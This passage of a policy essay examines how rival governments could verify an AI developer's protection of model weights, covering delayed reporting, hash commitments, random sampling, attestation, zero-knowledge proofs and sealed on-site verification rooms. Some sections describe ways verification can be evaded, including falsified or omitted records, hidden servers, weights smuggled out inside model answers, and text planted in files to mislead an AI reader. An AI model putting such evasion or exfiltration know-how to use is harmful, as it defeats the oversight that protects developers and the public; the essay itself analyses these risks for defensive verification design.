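Security data describes a defence that is still in use, and an attacker who understands that defence may be able to get around it. The developer could change its passwords after sharing the data, but it could hardly redesign the building or replace its staff each time. Missile telemetry is different because the test is over by the time a rival receives the data. The data might help the rival design missile defences, but knowing how fast a missile accelerated in a past test does not let the rival disable it later.

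Copying START I's 50-day deadline would remove some of the danger. The developer deleted the emergency account on 2 April and could withhold its record of the account until 22 May. By then a rival could no longer use the account, but it would still learn about the engineers' habits from the record. The verifier might also have spent seven weeks relying on a rule that had already failed.

The verifier would also have trouble detecting a lie. Under START I, an American ship could record a Soviet missile's broadcast and check it against the tape the Soviets supplied, but a computer cluster broadcasts nothing for the verifier to record. START I's requirement to explain gaps in the data would still be worth copying, because a developer that had to account for every missing minute in its access log would find it harder to omit the awkward ones without lying outright.

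### Sharing within one government

American agencies share detailed security data with CISA, and even this took years to arrange. CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme began in 2012. Tools on an agency's network collect information about its devices, compare their settings with the approved ones and send the results to the agency's dashboard. CISA can query every agency's dashboard from a central one.

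According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, agencies at first had to share only summary-level data with CISA. The requirement later changed to object-level data, which roughly means records of individual devices. A summary might show that an agency had 40 machines with overdue updates, while object-level data would identify those machines.

The change took a presidential order, which in May 2021 gave civilian agencies 75 days to sign or update agreements to give CISA object-level data. It also required agencies to hand over logs on request when CISA and the FBI needed them to deal with an incident, and it referred to a new law that lets CISA search civilian networks for intruders without first asking the agency. *Agencies are sharing cyber data with CISA, officials say* (FCW, 2022) reports that every civilian agency had updated its agreement by May 2022. A CISA official told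 Congress that he had met no resistance, partly because the agencies' technology chiefs gained a better view of their networks.

CISA's June 2026 order on software flaws requires agencies to report the status of their flaws automatically through the dashboard. These reports are similar to the light in the thought experiment, but much more detailed. Sending them to CISA is reasonable because it wants the flaws fixed and has no wish to exploit them.

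Security monitoring data has been poor even when the parties sharing it are on the same side. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed 23 large civilian agencies for *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025). Of these, 22 said the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme had helped reduce their exposure to attack, but 20 reported problems with the quality of their data or with combining it. Sixteen had problems with their hardware inventories, such as listing a device twice. Officials from 21 agencies said they had not fully implemented the parts of CDM that protect networks and data. GAO had earlier estimated that the programme would cost around $10 billion through 2031.

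Between rivals, an ordinary inventory mistake could cause a diplomatic dispute. In 2020, GAO found that one agency's tools had assigned at least two identifiers to about 40% of its hardware. If the hypothetical developer had 1,000 machines and the same fault, its inventory would list at least 1,400. A suspicious verifier who could find only 1,000 might conclude that the developer was hiding the rest, while a developer that really was hiding machines could blame the software.

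CISA also has less access than the dashboard suggests. A separate arrangement lets it use the agencies' endpoint software directly, but by March 2025 only five of the 23 agencies had fully joined and another five had partly joined. CISA cannot require the others to take part. In June 2026, CDM's manager said every agency was on the dashboard and CISA had finished helping agencies install endpoint software, according to MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*. But installing the software does not by itself let CISA use it, and in May 2026 GAO still listed all four of its 2025 recommendations as open, including the one on this access.

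CISA is now trying to attract federal agencies with a free service that would collect and analyse their logs on a platform it runs. MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Scale SIEM as a Service Across Federal Agencies* reports that CISA has a backlog of interested agencies and expects the service to give its own staff a wider view of threats. A developer might also accept more monitoring in return for better defences, though probably not monitoring by a rival government.

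The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are outside these arrangements. The 2021 order left them out of its definition of civilian agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget's 2026 logging rules exempt their sensitive systems. These agencies' networks are probably the closest government equivalent to a cluster that holds unreleased models. If the agencies don't send their telemetry to another part of their own government, a developer is unlikely to agree to send its own to Beijing or Washington.

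### What threat-sharing schemes exchange

The 2021 order did require the Defense Department and CISA's parent department to share their emergency instructions on cyber threats with each other. Each then had seven days to report whether it would adopt the other's guidance. These instructions describe a threat and how to respond to it, and they reveal much less about either department's own defences than its logs would.

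Threat-sharing schemes between companies or allied governments mostly exchange indicators of compromise, such as an internet address that attackers used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, along with descriptions of the attackers' methods. Many American industries, including banking and electricity, have centres for this purpose. MISP, a free platform that began in Belgium's armed forces, lets organisations exchange indicators automatically. The White House (2021) wanted the government's technology suppliers to share information about threats and incidents in standard formats where possible.

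A bank can help other banks block an attack by sharing the attacker's internet address, without revealing which of its own servers the attacker reached or for how long. AI developers have a similar arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members share information about threats and about flaws in their models and safeguards. Sharing a flaw is riskier than sharing an attacker's address, so it requires more trust in the other members.

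A foreign government could not learn from indicators whether the hypothetical developer's cluster still blocks a request with only one approval. Sharing indicators with a rival could also backfire. If the developer found an intruder's tool on its network and sent the tool's fingerprint to the government that had planted it, that government would learn of the discovery and could switch to another tool. Washington and Beijing could more safely exchange indicators about criminal gangs that threaten developers in both countries, provided neither government was secretly working with those gangs.

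## Sharing proofs instead of raw security data

A verifier checking a developer's defences does not always need to see the raw security records, or to see them while a failure lasts. The claim that any data showing a failure would also help an attacker is strongest when the verifier needs both.

### Waiting for the repair

Suppose the hypothetical developer checks its controls every day, repairs any failure within three days and sends each day's results to the verifier seven days later. An engineer creates the emergency account on the night of 20 March. The check on 21 March finds it, the developer deletes it by 24 March, and the verifier learns of it on 28 March. In the worst case, a failure begins just after a check, and the verifier learns of it eight days later, at least four days after the developer repaired it.

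Under this rule, the rival would see the six-hour red light a week too late to use it. To avoid showing when repairs tend to be slow, the developer should report only whether each repair met the three-day limit, not how long it took.

Repairs that outlast the delay are harder to handle. If the developer may withhold a result until the repair is complete, the rival can infer from a missing result that something is still broken. If the developer has to send the result anyway, the rival receives a description of an open weakness. The delay therefore has to be longer than the slowest repair, not the average one. If a repair seems likely to take longer than that, the developer could disconnect the affected machine.

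Delayed results let the verifier hold the developer accountable by counting failures, checking whether the developer met its deadlines and complaining if it didn't. But they come too late for the verifier to stop a theft, since copying a terabyte can take 13 minutes. An agreement would also need to require faster reporting of actual thefts, because keeping a theft secret protects very little once the thief has the weights and the developer has closed the way in.

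### Fixing the record in advance

A dishonest developer could use the seven days to tidy up its results. To show that it hasn't, it can commit to its records as it makes them, using hashes like those that CMMC contractors compute for their evidence files:

1. Every hour, the cluster gathers its access records and its current account list into a batch and adds a long random number.
2. The developer computes the hash of the batch and sends it to the verifier, which notes when it arrived.
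3. The developer keeps the batch itself.
4. Inspectors later visit the site and pick batches at random.
5. The developer opens those batches. The inspectors recompute each hash, compare it with the one they already hold, and look for violations.

If the developer can't produce a batch, or the hash doesn't match, it fails the inspection.

A batch from a quiet night may contain little except standard text, so without the random number, a rival could guess the contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Imamura points out in *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper on checking secret software, that a hash protects only contents that are hard to guess.

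The developer can also reveal one record without opening the whole batch. It hashes each record separately, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) describes this structure, called a Merkle tree. To prove that one record belongs to a batch of 1,000, the developer needs to show only that record and ten hashes.

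The hash has to cover everything that matters in a record. *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposal for automated compliance records, includes a sample record of a login check. The record lists three users without a second login step and two old access keys, one of them 203 days old. Its hash covers the record's identifier, its status and the customer's workspace. If the hash works as described, somebody could change "three users" to "none" without changing it. Inspectors should also read opened records on site, because findings like these would be useful to an attacker.

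If a share v of the batches shows a violation, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − v)^n

If 1% of batches contain violations, a verifier who picks 300 batches has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft on how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips, gives the same figure. If only one batch in 1,000 contains a violation, the chance with 300 picks falls to 26%, and the verifier needs 3,000 picks to reach 95%. The total number of batches hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of picks.

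The hypothetical developer produces 8,760 hourly batches a year. The table shows how well 300 picks would detect three events from its history, assuming every affected batch shows the problem.

| Event | Batches affected | Chance that 300 picks include one |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency account exists for 13 days | 312 | Over 99.99% |
| Critical update is missing for six hours | 6 | 19% |
| Thief copies a terabyte in 13 minutes | 1 | 3.4% |

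Sampling is therefore good at finding long lapses but can easily miss a single theft. Cankaya argues for sampling because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time, while the verifier has to catch it only once. This argument works for a state that secretly trains a model, which would take weeks of forbidden work, but a thief may need to succeed only once. To catch thefts, a program on the developer's premises should read every batch.

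Matching hashes prove that the developer hasn't changed its records since it sent the hashes, but not that the records were true or complete to begin with. If the account check never covered the test server, every batch will match, but none will include the forgotten copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, gives the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. This wouldn't change the cluster's account list.

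### Checking data without seeing it

Inspectors who open a batch still see raw records. Four other methods aim to give the verifier an answer without showing it the underlying data.

| Method | Claim it supports | What the verifier has to trust | What it sees | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A machine is running a particular program | The chip maker and the machine's physical security | Hashes and test results | On the market; audits of secret code are at the prototype stage |
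| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation on hidden data gave a certain result | The mathematics and whoever supplied the data | The result | Fast prototypes for lists of software; slow for large AI models |
| Joint computation | A total or comparison across several parties' data | The mathematics and every party's honesty about its data | The agreed output | Tried on real company data in 2020 |
| Analysis inside the facility | Records passed an agreed test | Its own computer on site and the guards around it | A verdict | A draft design, with pilots of some parts |

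### Remote attestation

Many server chips can set aside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects. The developer could use this check to show that the software guarding its weights is the version that requires a second approval.

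If that software is public, the verifier can compute the expected hash itself. If it is secret, Imamura explains, the verifier learns only that some program with that hash is running, and has to take the developer's word for what it does. Imamura proposes running a public auditing program in the protected area to examine the secret code. The chip then signs the result together with the code's hash. Another public program builds the working version from the code and links their hashes. The verifier can then conclude that the running software was built from the code that passed the audit, without seeing either. Imamura's prototype covers the auditing step, using a security scanner for Python programs.

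Attesting the guarding software would not have revealed the emergency account, because the engineer changed a list of accounts, not the program. Imamura's method can also examine settings files, so the developer could include the account list. But the hash would then change whenever somebody joined or left the team, and the auditing program would have to run again each time.

The developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that the verifier specify in advance which audit it requires.

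Trust in the hardware is a bigger problem between rival states. Imamura cites research in which people with physical access to a machine could extract the signing keys from current chips using equipment that cost under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge reports, and a host has physical access to all its own machines. Imamura therefore suggests having a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, run the auditing programs. It is hard to think of a cloud provider that both the US and China would consider neutral. The chip makers whose technology Imamura discusses, including Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are also all American.

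### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital just after researchers disclose a serious flaw in a common piece of software. The hospital needs to know whether its clinical system contains that software so it can decide whether to disconnect the system. The supplier doesn't want to share its full list of components, and the hospital has good reason not to accept a denial without proof.

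In their system, the supplier commits to the list when it releases the product. When the hospital later asks about a particular flaw, it receives a proof that the affected component is or isn't on the list. Sorger and colleagues produced and checked such proofs for four real open-source projects. In separate speed tests, which used artificial lists and more than 43,000 real ones, every operation took well under a second. Because the public can see which packages depend on which, an observer could use a proof that one component was absent to infer that others were absent too, but fewer than two on average. The full list would reveal far more, and Sorger and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which even a minimal list helped attackers build working exploits with a 77% success rate.

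Castiglione and colleagues' prototype proves that all the hidden components come from official sources and meet a policy, such as one that bars known flaws.

For a developer facing a rival, though, a proof that the cluster contains a flawed component would reveal a weakness, just as the red light would, and would also identify the flaw. The cryptography hides everything except the answer, but the rival could use the answer to plan an attack. The governments therefore have to choose a statement that is safe to answer either way. For example, the developer could prove at the end of April that it repaired every critical flaw found in March within three days. A failed proof would embarrass the developer but would not reveal a flaw that a rival could still exploit, provided the developer had finished its repairs by then.

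Such a proof should be practical, since it only compares dates in records whose hashes the verifier already holds. Proofs about large calculations take much longer to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for work that takes as much computation as an AI code review.

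Researchers have also combined proofs with random sampling. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a formal version for AI models. The developer commits to its model, the auditor draws a random set of test questions, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. The same method could let inspectors check a random batch of security records without reading them. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, think full zero-knowledge auditing is best suited to audits on demand, where lighter methods can't match its guarantees. It would therefore suit a monthly proof better than an hourly one.

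### Joint computation on private data

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes a project called SCRAM that used this method on real security data in 2020. Seven large companies, with an average of 50,000 employees, contributed encrypted records of 50 security incidents. The system calculated which missing precautions had cost the most money, and each company then used its own key to help decrypt only that result.

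The companies learned that three kinds of failure had each caused more than $1 million in total losses. One was communication over unauthorised ports, which are network entrances that should be closed. Every company had reported blocking these ports, so the blocks may have had gaps, or some companies may have been mistaken about their own networks. The calculation couldn't show which, because it depended on the accuracy of the companies' answers.

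SCRAM's approach works less well for two rival states and adds little to an agreement between them. If the United States and China added up the overdue updates at their developers, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. They could instead calculate only whether both sides met a limit, but if the answer were no, a side that had met the limit would know that the other had not. Joint computation protects secrets much better when many parties take part, so it might suit an industry body that wants to know which controls fail most often.

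### A sealed room in the data centre

Cankaya's draft proposes putting the verifier's computer in a sealed room inside the host's data centre. A simple device on the network link would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, hash it and send the verifier only the hashes. The host would store the traffic. When the verifier picks a hash, the host would send the matching data to the computer in the sealed room.

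The room contains at least three independently sourced computers: one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hash and runs the agreed test. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. It travels along an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides see what leaves. The host first re-sends the message through its own equipment, at a slightly random time, in case the verifier's computer has hidden information in the timing or the light signal. The verifier's computer then confirms that the host passed the message on unchanged.

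This arrangement does not need a chip that both sides trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. But they have built systems that analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or fail. Those systems are a reasonable precedent for a sealed room, although a warhead measurement is much simpler than a data centre's traffic.

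The same kind of room could read all 8,760 of the developer's hourly batches of security records and report once a month whether every request for the weights had two approvals. For less regular records, such as engineers' notes from an outage, Cankaya points to an experimental system in which an AI model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The model can make mistakes, and somebody could plant text in the files to mislead it, so people would need to check its answers.

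A test can fail because of a technical fault, and the draft does not settle how the two governments would tell this from cheating. Faults could also leak a little information, because the verifier's computer could give a wrong answer on purpose and the resulting failure would reveal one yes-or-no fact about the data to the computer's owners. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a limit for faults and investigating if they exceed it.

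### Pilots for chips, and what exists for security

Two organisations are building and testing parts of such systems, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system combines network taps with a method that recomputes a model's answers to check that they came from the declared model, even when repeated runs differ slightly.

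Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with NVIDIA H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the negative ones. This is better than letting the designers test their own work. Amodo's account gives no results from either project, so it is too early to know how well the methods resist a determined opponent.

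Amodo's example claims are about chip use: that a cluster is answering questions and not training, that it runs a particular model, or that training follows agreed code and data. A cluster could satisfy all three even if an emergency account gave one person access to the weights.

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated these methods on a two-person rule, an account list or the other controls around model weights. The closest work addresses related problems. The two prototypes for lists of software components could support a claim about known flaws. *IVeri* (2022) presents a prototype that checks whether networks' routing settings comply with an agreement between them, without revealing the settings. *Prezta* (2026), which concerns industrial control systems, uses cryptographic proofs to show that a decision to grant access followed the rules. It suggests that a system could also refuse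 any request that the user had not already entered in a tamper-evident log. This comes closest to the two-person rule, but *Prezta* describes itself as a first step towards possible production systems.

However, recomputing a model's answers could help against one kind of theft, in which a thief hides the weights in the answers sent to customers. If the verifier's computer can work out what the model should have written, any differences in the actual answers could reveal hidden data. Cankaya cites research that uses recomputation to limit how much stolen data a model's answers could carry.

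Sampling works well here because the thief has to repeat the violation. Suppose the service sends out four terabytes of text a day and the thief replaces one answer in 1,000 with pieces of the weights. He gets about four gigabytes a day, so stealing a terabyte takes 250 days. If the verifier checks 300 random answers a day and recognises any false one, it has a 26% chance of catching him each day and will almost certainly catch him within a month. The check would not detect a thief who took the weights out by another route.

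### Objections and the designers' replies

All these methods can produce a valid proof from false data. Sorger and colleagues, for example, assume that the supplier's list of components is honest, but acknowledge that suppliers have an incentive to leave out flawed ones. Cankaya proposes collecting evidence with devices that the verifier supplies, so that the host's own records aren't the only source. The verifier can also reanalyze old data with better software, and a cheating host can't know what that software will detect. This is a fairly strong answer for network traffic but a weaker one for an account list, which exists only on the developer's computers. For the list, inspectors would still have to test the check themselves with a harmless account, as a FedRAMP assessor might.

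A host can also leave a system out of what it discloses. Cankaya accepts that the design doesn't cover data centres the verifier doesn't know about, and considers the solutions more political than technical. When the concern is model weights, the hidden system may be a single server or a drive in a desk, which tracking large numbers of chips would not find. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests rewards for whistleblowers, who might know where such a system is kept.

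The most serious objection for the host is that monitoring equipment could give intruders a new way into its systems. Designers try to make the equipment too simple to misuse. Cankaya's network devices would have fixed functions that nobody could reprogram, and the host would see everything they sent. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests data diodes, which let information out of a system but no commands in. Baker and colleagues also call for vetting the devices extensively and tightly limiting what they can do.

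These precautions should work reasonably well for a device that only produces hashes. The sealed room is riskier because it has to run complicated software on sensitive data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there, but notes that the room might contain only three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre. A room for security records would also not need to hold the model weights, but it would still hold the developer's logs, so the host would have to guard it about as carefully as the cluster.

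### What to share at once, later or only in person

Whether a claim is safe to share immediately depends mainly on what a rival could do with an unfavourable answer. Nobody has tested such a scheme between rival states, so the following division is a judgement based on the methods above.

| Claim | When the verifier could learn it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has committed this hour's records | Continuously | The hash doesn't reveal the contents |
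| The seals on the verifier's equipment are intact | Continuously | A broken seal reveals little about the developer's defences |
| Data leaving a research cluster is below the agreed limit | Continuously | If a copy may already have left, secrecy protects little |
| Every request for the weights had two approvals | After a delay | A current exception could be a way in |
| The developer installed critical updates on time | After a delay, as one answer a month | A prompt answer would show when to attack |
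| Staff investigated every security alert on time | After a delay | A prompt answer could tell an intruder whether anyone had noticed him |
| The list of machines holding weights is complete | Through visits | A forgotten or hidden copy leaves no entry in the declared records |
| Staff follow the rules during an outage | Through visits | The records may not show what engineers do when systems fail |
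| No intruder is inside the network | Through visits, and never with certainty | A skilled intruder may have altered the records |

If both sides came to trust the hardware, the continuous group could include attestation that the agreed checking program is running. Until then, the verifier should treat the attestation as supporting evidence.

The verifier would learn from the continuous claims in the table that the developer is keeping records, that nobody has disturbed the equipment and that no large transfer has crossed the metered line. But it would have to wait about a week to learn whether the two-person rule was working on a given day.

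Useful data therefore doesn't always help an attacker. It nearly always does when it reveals a weakness that is still open and that outsiders can't find for themselves. Once the developer has repaired the weakness, the two governments can share information about it with much less danger, and a hash sent at the time makes the record hard to alter afterwards.

Visits remain necessary for anything that the developer's records leave out. On a visit, an inspector will learn some of the developer's weaknesses. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping her notes on site and letting only agreed conclusions leave, but she will still remember what she saw.
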